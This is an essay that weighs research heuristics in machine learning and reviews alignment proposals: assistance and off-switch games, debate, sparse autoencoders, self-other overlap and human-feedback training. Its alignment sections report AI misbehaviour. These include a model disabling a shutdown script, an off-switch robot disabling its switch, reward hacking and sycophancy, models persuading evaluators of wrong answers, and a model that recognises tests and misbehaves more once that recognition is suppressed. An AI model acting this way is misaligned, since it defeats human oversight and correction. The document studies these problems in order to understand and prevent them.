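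The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that scientists learn from the record even this well. In *A Theory with No Strings Attached*, Scientific American's extract from her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, she accepts that theorists have to choose what to work on before anyone can test it. But she calls their criteria mostly "social and aesthetic" and doubts that these are self-correcting. *Beauty Does Not Equal Truth, in Physics or Elsewhere*, also in Scientific American, quotes her complaint that physicists remember the cases in which beauty worked and decide afterwards that the wrong ideas weren't so beautiful. She says experiments have ruled out hundreds of beautiful theories, including theories of unified forces and extra symmetries.

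Frank Wilczek (2018), who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, disagreed with much of this in *Has elegance betrayed physics?*, his review of the book. He thinks progress in fundamental physics has slowed largely because earlier theories were so successful that they are hard to improve. That may explain the slowdown, but we still don't have a count of the beautiful theories that failed.

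Hossenfelder's criticism applies only partly to machine learning. A researcher can test a new optimizer within a week, while a physicist may wait decades for an accelerator, so bad taste should get corrected sooner in machine learning. The exceptions are ideas that supposedly work only at enormous scale. Selective memory, however, is as much of a problem in machine learning as in physics.

### The brain as proof of possibility

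The brain gives researchers a working example, which elegance can't. It learns language and recognises objects on about 20 watts, so we know that a physical system can do these things. An existence proof like this is most useful against claims that something is impossible, as in Sutskever's argument about ten-layer networks.

Knowing that a solution exists doesn't tell us which of its details matter. If neuroscientists list 20 features of the brain that might be important, there are more than a million combinations to copy. We know that all 20 work together with the rest of the brain, but not whether any one of them helps by itself, or whether a useful combination will run well on the processors we have.

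The brain is an existence proof that networks of biological neurons can be intelligent, but strictly speaking, it doesn't prove that networks of much simpler artificial units can be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports that matching the complexity of a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Engineers found out whether simpler units were enough by building networks of them.

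Gershman, whose case histories appeared earlier, has a more general objection. Most researchers who look to the brain say they want its computational principles, not its anatomy. But they need a computational theory to find those principles in recordings of neurons, so the theory can't come from the recordings. Gershman points out that many of the theories neuroscientists use came from other fields. Information theory led to models of efficient coding in the senses, Fourier analysis to models of how the visual system handles patterns of different fineness, and statistical mechanics to models of memory.

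Gershman's argument is a little too strong. Data can show that a theory is wrong or draw attention to a problem, and a rough theory may be enough to start with. McCulloch and Pitts needed logic to describe a network of neurons, but they would have had no reason to describe one if they hadn't known about neurons. The argument works better against the idea that collecting more brain data will by itself produce new algorithms.

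Gershman suggests a weaker test in place of inspiration, which he calls convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Temporal-difference learning passed this test when the dopamine results appeared. Backpropagation hasn't, yet developers use it to train every leading model. He considers convergence neither necessary nor sufficient, and recommends it mainly for choosing among algorithms that existing benchmarks can't separate.

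The test is weaker when neuroscientists and engineers don't arrive at an algorithm independently. Neuroscientists often search the brain for whatever engineers have recently invented, and in an organ with 86 billion neurons they may well find something similar. A match is stronger evidence if they could easily have failed to find one. Engineers also can't use convergence to decide what to invent, because they need to have proposed the algorithm already.

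The best argument for still looking to the brain is that brains have abilities artificial networks lack, and copying more biological detail is a reasonable way to look for them. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that adding such detail would play a huge role in enabling networks to reason. In preliminary work from 2024, his team found that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. The team has also proposed imitating neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain over seconds or minutes, to help networks keep learning without retraining.

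Ramaswamy accepts that too much detail requires too much computation, and says researchers have to find a "sweet spot". They can find it only by running ablations and comparing against matched baselines, because biology doesn't show where it is. The brain is therefore a valuable source of ideas to try, but it gives no reason to keep believing in an idea after the experiments go badly.

### Hardware as a rival explanation

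An idea can also succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation, finally made deep networks practical. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

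The hardware lottery makes every heuristic harder to score. For example, an observer in 2000 would have marked brain-inspired networks as a failure. It also affects the bitter lesson, because the price of computation has fallen much faster for some operations than for others, so a method that "scales with computation" is often one that scales on matrix multipliers.

Hardware may also explain why simple methods did better than beautiful theories in the controlled tests. A design that repeats a few standard operations looks simple, and it is also easy to program and uses processors efficiently. If hardware determines which methods succeed, and researchers learn their taste from those methods, then part of what they call elegance may be a good fit with graphics processors, and their taste would be useful for as long as the chips stay the same.

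Hooker acknowledges that the explanation is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. It is also a convenient excuse for any failed idea. It is most believable when an idea does well in small, fair tests but is too expensive to scale up, which wasn't the case for capsule routing.

One detail in her history favours the brain-inspiration heuristic. In essays from the early 1980s, researchers correctly argued from biological evidence that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, about 20 years before that hardware was cheap.

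*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which also creates a market for them. But Hooker estimated that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to improve what already sells. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could shut out rivals such as text diffusion, which generates text using a method similar to one used for images.

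### Brooks and Welling on built-in knowledge

Sutton would say that none of these arguments matters much, because methods that exploit computation win in the end. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to him within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people still supply the ingenuity, but now use it to design the architecture, training procedure and dataset instead of writing rules. He wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including people, data and electricity.

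Brooks's accounting is fair, and he anticipated Rogers's point about human knowledge in training text. Later work weakened his main example, though. He thought that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude". A year later, the Vision Transformer dropped most of the structure that builds in this knowledge and still did very well when trained on enough images.

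Sutton's own examples contain more built-in knowledge than he suggests. Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from chess expertise. A rule about rooks behind pawns that might soon make a capture was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses that a purely self-taught program would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He says "ultimately" is the weak word in Sutton's claim because it could mean five years or a hundred.

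Max Welling, a machine learning researcher who helped develop equivariant networks, also responded to Sutton in 2019. In an early 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, he described a trade-off between data and inductive bias. A correct assumption lets a network learn from less data, but a slightly wrong one limits how well the network can perform.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a network with a slightly wrong assumption has an error of 0.02 + 100/n after n examples, and a network without it has an error of 1,000/n. With 10,000 examples, the assumption cuts the error from 10% to 3%. The two networks are equal at 45,000 examples. With 100,000, the network without the assumption has an error of 1%, while the other has an error of 2.1% and can never get below 2%. If the assumption were exactly right, the 0.02 would vanish and the first network would always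 have the lower error.

This explains Sutton's pattern of early gains followed by a plateau as the result of assumptions that are only roughly true. It also explains the exceptions in physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are exact. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) similarly proves that, in a general model of learning, concepts make up for scarce data but lose their value when data is abundant. According to *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025), Sutskever likewise thinks most methods stop helping at scale because they were "extra training data in disguise".

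Large models with loose assumptions need plentiful data that covers their intended use. In a talk on materials science, Keith Butler (2026) reported that they do surprisingly well with such data, while built-in physics can capture behaviour that the training data never included.

Welling says that even a correct symmetry can make training harder, an effect the invented numbers leave out. Restricting the weights makes good solutions more difficult to reach, so training on randomly rotated examples sometimes works better than building the symmetry in. He says the field is full of contradictory claims about this. He also accepts one form of the bitter lesson, that an architecture should always be able to scale unless the dataset is tiny.

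According to *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári called it a fallacy that more data and less structure always win, and said the actual bitter lesson is "We can't predict what works, what won't work."

### When to keep debugging

If prediction is that hard, the remaining case for a top-down belief is that it keeps people from giving up too early. To see when that helps, suppose a right idea fails a trial 60% of the time, because of bugs and bad settings, while a wrong idea fails 95% of the time and looks good by luck the other 5%. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the idea is right by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Someone who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, drops to 39% after one failure. Five independent failures multiply the starting odds by 0.10, which lowers the belief to 9%.

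| Starting belief | After one failure | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 85% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

A researcher who starts out 99% confident in an idea can fail ten times and still think it has a 50% chance of being right. Whether this persistence is admirable depends on how often such confidence is justified.

Suppose each trial takes 1 unit of effort and a right idea is worth 10 units once it works. Assume also that if a wrong idea passes by luck, somebody notices without further effort and the project ends. Another trial is worthwhile if the researcher's belief that the idea is right, times 0.4 times 10, is more than 1, so the belief must be above 25%. A researcher who starts at 50% gives up after three failures, and one who starts at 90% gives up after eight. If half of their ideas are right, the less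 confident researcher gains an average of 1.5 units per idea and the more confident one gains 0.3. If 90% are right, they gain 5.0 and 6.0 respectively. The more confident researcher does better only if more than about 72% of the ideas are right.

That would require very reliable taste. If one idea in ten succeeds, raising the chance to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 81. A ratio of 2.25, as in the invented field, raises it to only 20%. Sutskever wants several qualities at once, which helps because the ratios of independent signs multiply. Two independent signs with ratios of 2.25 each would raise the chance to 36%. But beauty, simplicity and elegance are far from independent, so counting them as three separate signs would exaggerate the evidence.

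A researcher can reasonably keep trying an idea that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. If the right idea is worth 100 instead of 10, another trial makes sense at any belief above 2.5%, and a researcher who starts at only 20% should make five attempts. *Beauty Does Not Equal Truth, in Physics or Elsewhere* mentions a paper by the philosopher Gregory Morgan, who argues that beauty should sometimes guide which theories scientists pursue even if it is no sign of truth. This could apply to a simple, general idea, because it would be useful in many places if it worked.

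The model also assumes that failures are independent. If the same undiscovered bug ruins five runs, they count as roughly one failure, and belief in the idea should be nearer 39% than 9%. Hinton's first attempt at dropout was sloppy by his own account. If a right idea fails 80% of sloppy trials, one failure should lower a belief of 50% only to 46%, so he had little reason to abandon the idea, whether or not he had a theory of the brain to support it. A failure in a careful test is stronger evidence. A researcher who first checks the code on a method known to work, and so cuts the failure rate of right ideas to 20%, can go from 50% to 17% after one failure and move on.

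## How elegant and brain-inspired alignment proposals have fared

Alignment proposals are plans for making an AI system reliably do what people intend. They are harder to test carefully than most machine learning ideas, because a proposal that fails on a powerful system could allow the harm it was meant to prevent. Alignment researchers have therefore relied on theory and analogy more than most of their colleagues in machine learning. Two well-known proposals came from game theory and the theory of computation, and two others came from neuroscience.

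### Assistance games and the off switch

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley described a game between a person and a machine. Both score points for satisfying the person's wishes, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to infer them from what the person does. Researchers now call this an assistance game. It is attractive because one assumption, that the machine is uncertain about what people want, should produce helpful and cautious behaviour without a list of rules.

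Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be the plan's value to the person, and count being off as 0. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting is

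Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 because the person will block the plan if it is bad, so the gain from waiting is Δ = 4. This gain is never negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

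Real people sometimes make the wrong choice. If they do so a fraction ε of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, which is still more than 2 if ε is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan will wait only if ε is below 5%. In this example, the robot defers only to people it thinks are wrong less often than it is. That is sometimes what we want. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

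*The Off-Switch Game* assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic and calculated what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) raised a more damaging objection by showing that a programming error in the robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey. Suppose the programmers forget that the plan could be harmful, so the robot is certain it is worth 10. When someone reaches for the switch, the robot concludes that the person is making a mistake. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − ε), less than acting, so the robot disables the switch in the situation the switch was meant for. Carey wanted a robot that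 would still obey if one small, verified module worked correctly, even if the rest of its beliefs were wrong, but found problems with the simple ways of building such a robot.

Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine's starting beliefs should leave room for any preferences people might have. This deals with the forgotten possibility, but the machine also needs to know how people make mistakes. Someone who presses the off switch may want the robot off, or may want it on and be confused, and the same behaviour fits both. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations of human behaviour are about as simple as the sensible one.

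*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a person who makes no mistakes may not reveal what they want through their actions. Suppose that filling the kettle is the only sensible first step for someone who wants tea, while someone who wants coffee could equally well fill the kettle or grind the beans. A machine that starts at 50% for each drink and sees the person fill the kettle should raise its probability for tea to only 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. The paper proposes that the person choose actions partly to inform the machine, and that the machine interpret them that way. It gives conditions under which this solves the game optimally.

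Assistance games count as not adopted. Their best practical test so far is in Minecraft, where in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant reduced the number of actions people had to take. Leading language models don't keep an explicit set of beliefs about what their users value, so the off-switch theorem doesn't describe them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The team found that the model had instructions to finish some mathematics problems and also to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

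### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through debate in 2018. Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling a lie would be harder than exposing one, which would make honesty the best strategy even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

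"AI Safety via Debate" argues mainly by analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking one adviser's proof. If the judge instead hears a debate between perfect players, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

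A debate gets this power by following only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a million numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the claimed total, at least one must also be false. The opponent picks a half with a false total and asks again. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

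This works only if the honest debater can find the false half. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could give a long argument that everyone suspected was wrong but nobody could find the error in. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. If one of 100 steps is false and nobody can tell which, challenging a step at random exposes the error 1% of the time. A judge who rejected every long argument of this kind would also reject sound ones.

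Experiments with judges have gone better than this suggests:

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018: handwritten digits | A network that sees six pixels | Random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023: questions about stories | People | One expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer | 74% | 84% |
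| Khan and colleagues, 2024: questions about stories | Language models | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024: questions about stories | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

In the story experiments, the debaters could read the story, and the judges could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The debaters' advantage was access to the text, and a quotation is easy to check. An AI system that understands physics better than its judge has a different kind of advantage. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak language models as judges of stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task, but debate improved on the judge answering alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and similar questions, the results were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues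 had found that reading one argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a passage.

Debate's supporters have also changed the theory. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version in which an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. In 2025 the same three proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to assign each a probability. The prover then disputes one of these estimates as too high or too low.

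An estimator who can't find the flaw in a 100-step argument can give each step a 99% probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound, so the estimator can cast doubt on it without locating the error. At 99.9% per step, the chance would be 90%. The proof needs a stability assumption that excludes arguments like this one, where tiny changes in the estimates greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show whether the questions people most need answered have stable arguments, which is an empirical question.

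Debate also counts as not adopted, since no leading developer is known to rely on it to train or supervise its models. But it has a better record than capsule networks did at a similar age, because several laboratories saw early gains and its own supporters found and published its main flaw.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network's developers could look for dangerous plans directly if they could read its internal activity. This is hard to do one neuron at a time, because researchers found many neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

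Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if the features point in directions 120° apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, measuring along either of the other directions gives cos 120° = −0.5, which a rectified unit turns into zero. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together, because when two are active at once, each appears at half strength.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. It borrows from sparse coding, a theory of the visual cortex. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe patches of natural photographs using as few active elements as possible, and the elements it learned resembled the edge detectors of simple cells. A sparse autoencoder does something similar with a language model's activations x. It turns them into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero,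 and uses the list to build a copy x̂. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Suppose x is (3, 4). Two features pointing along the axes can copy it with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. One feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can copy it with strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. The penalty also makes the basic method understate how strongly features are active. With λ = 1, a strength of 4.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, lower than the exact copy's 5.

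Early results were exciting. In 2023 Anthropic extracted thousands of features from a small model, most of which made sense to people. In 2024 it found millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* said that even people who had only laughed at the examples had an intuitive sense of what the method could do.

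A demonstration like that has no matched baseline. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind provided one by training classifiers to recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. They had predicted that a classifier using a few understandable features would handle new tricks better, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples.

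The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copies of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the copies had lost relevant information. The features did help the team notice a flaw in their data, which was that harmless and harmful prompts were formatted differently.

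Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. The team had wanted the autoencoders to win, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they recalled being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they worked hard enough on a baseline. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, reported that sparse autoencoders, like some other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that showed signs of social emotion when analyzed with standard statistics. An explanation that makes sense to people is therefore weak evidence that a network works that way.

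Sparse autoencoders fall into the niche category. DeepMind's team reduced its work on them but still considers them good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model. The team thinks a purpose-built dataset works better when people know what they want to find.

### The return to individual neurons

By late 2026 researchers were also questioning the reason for building sparse autoencoders. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had pointed out that a neuron can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

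In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped publish the original evidence for superposition in an image network and now thinks that evidence was misread. Much of the mess in that network came from ordinary design problems. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Many of the seemingly unrelated things a neuron detects can also be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

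Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also makes an attractive claim, which needs the same testing as the one it replaces.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) began some of that testing in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model, given these descriptions, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

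inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so an explanation of what the model does with one word has 20 times as many parts. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a whole model, even if every neuron is perfectly clear. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the 90% estimate.

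*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

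*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. They were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Matching trained methods is a point in their favour because neurons are already part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder takes considerable compute to train. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the linear probe, also a trained classifier, did best at detection in 2025.

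### Empathy through shared representations

In the November 2025 interview in which he described his research taste, Sutskever also suggested why an AI system might come to care about others. He said that people model other minds with the same circuits they use to model themselves, because this is the most efficient way, and that empathy emerges as a result. He thought it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, since the AI would itself be sentient. The idea has the qualities he looks for, including a brain mechanism and a single cause for a complicated virtue. He offered it as a possibility and reported no experiment testing it.

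Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio had already tried something close to it. In 2024 they published *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, citing research that links empathy in people to overlapping brain activity for oneself and others. They gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else. Training then reduced

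|activations for "self" − activations for "other"|²

at a chosen layer. It didn't directly reward honest answers.

The main test was a story in which a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to search, and the model knows which one contains a valuable object. After training, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.3% in a model with 27 billion weights, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. General abilities hardly changed in Mistral-7B and declined slightly in the two larger models.

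These are large effects from a short training run, but most people would want an honest assistant to mislead a burglar. The test measures whether the model points to the room it would choose itself, and the training makes its processing about other people more like its processing about itself. A model could therefore pass by losing track of whose choice it is describing, without caring about anyone. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that their models could still distinguish their own knowledge from another person's in a simple story. A stronger experiment would compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of honest answers, using long tasks where deception gives the model an advantage.

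The neuroscience also has a gap, because shared circuits are not enough for empathy. Using your own mind to predict someone else's helps a con artist as much as a nurse, and people don't care about their rivals in proportion to how well they understand them. Self-other overlap counts as not adopted, although two years is a short time to judge it.

### Training on human feedback

The most widely used alignment method began with the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour they can't specify. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. About 900 answers, which took people less than an hour to give, were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip.

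For a language model, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the scores predict that 73% of people will prefer A. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

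Few people call reinforcement learning from human feedback elegant. It stacks one learned approximation on another and usually needs careful tuning. It resembles an assistance game without the most important part, the machine's continuing uncertainty about what people want. The off-switch result depended on that uncertainty, whereas the standard version of this method fixes a single estimate and optimizes for it. But the method worked on existing models, and developers now use its descendants, some of which replace human comparisons with another model's, as part of training nearly every leading assistant.

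Its failures follow from the fact that it rewards what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them:

- In the 2017 work, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it.
- In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues found that if training continues for long enough, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality they are supposed to measure starts to fall.
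- In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.
- In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering, partly because training had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings.

The most worrying result comes from a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Training on human feedback made a model no better at difficult reading questions or programming tasks, but it did make the model better at persuading people that its answers were right. Evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers 24% more often on the reading questions and 18% more often on the programming tasks.

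Human feedback is the only one of the five methods that counts as in use in leading models under the scoring rules. But adoption is weaker evidence of success here than it was for optimizers. Companies adopted human feedback because it makes assistants pleasant and useful, and a method can do that without making them safe.

### Clean theory against tests on real models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a stark case for theory in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that people have to align the first dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure could kill everyone who might have learned from it. Engineers ordinarily learn from their mistakes, but on his view alignment researchers can't rely on that, so they need to understand the problem deeply enough to get it right in advance.

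In 2016, Christiano proposed the opposite strategy, which he called *prosaic AI alignment*. He thought that scaling up existing techniques might produce powerful systems without any new insight into intelligence, so researchers should work on aligning such systems. Debate and training on human feedback both came out of this approach, so prosaic researchers aren't necessarily hostile to theory.

DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends pragmatic interpretability, a stricter approach in which each project should have a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model whose solution would be real evidence of progress. The team admits to a bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques and advises trying the simplest ones first, such as reading the model's written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer expects to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems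 are thinking. The field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to the introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin.

One researcher replied to the DeepMind essay that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. The researcher argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and that whole areas of AI safety no longer even try to solve the central problem. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The essay does say that some of the field should follow curiosity, but it predicts that too many people will do so anyway because they enjoy it.

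*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever wins that comparison, whether or not it produces any understanding. This warning also applies to the record in earlier sections, since comparing a method with a matched baseline measures only what someone decided to score. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of what a circuit in a neural network is, and that more experiments on circuits won't supply one.

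Anthropic's interpretability team has also become more pragmatic. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, and now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may reveal less. Another is that the team has had to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems.

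### Rare failures and systems that recognise tests

The record of capability ideas favours the pragmatists, but in capability research average scores matter and feedback is quick. If an optimizer fails on one run in a hundred, someone restarts the run. Alignment has to hold even in rare cases. If a system behaves well in 300 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves at most about 1% of the time. At a million tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million tests without a failure.

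Those figures assume that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but according to the DeepMind essay, the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. A perfect score on 300 tests would be very strong evidence of safety if the system couldn't tell it was being tested, because a system that misbehaved 8% of the time would almost certainly fail at least one.

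This also makes persistence riskier. The debugging model in the previous section assumed that if a wrong idea passes a trial by luck, somebody soon notices before it does any harm. With an alignment method, a false success may go unnoticed until the system is in use. A researcher who believes too strongly in an elegant safety method may persuade a company to release something dangerous, while the same mistake about an optimizer wastes some time.

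The theorists are right that good average results don't establish safety, but that doesn't mean an elegant theory does. A proof would help, though it protects people only where its assumptions hold. The off-switch theorem is correct, but it stops applying when a programmer forgets a possibility, and prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments. An inelegant proof with weaker assumptions, like the one Carey hoped to base on a small verified module, would be worth more than an elegant proof with stronger ones. A simple theory can even make things worse if it is simple because it leaves out the ways people and machines go wrong.

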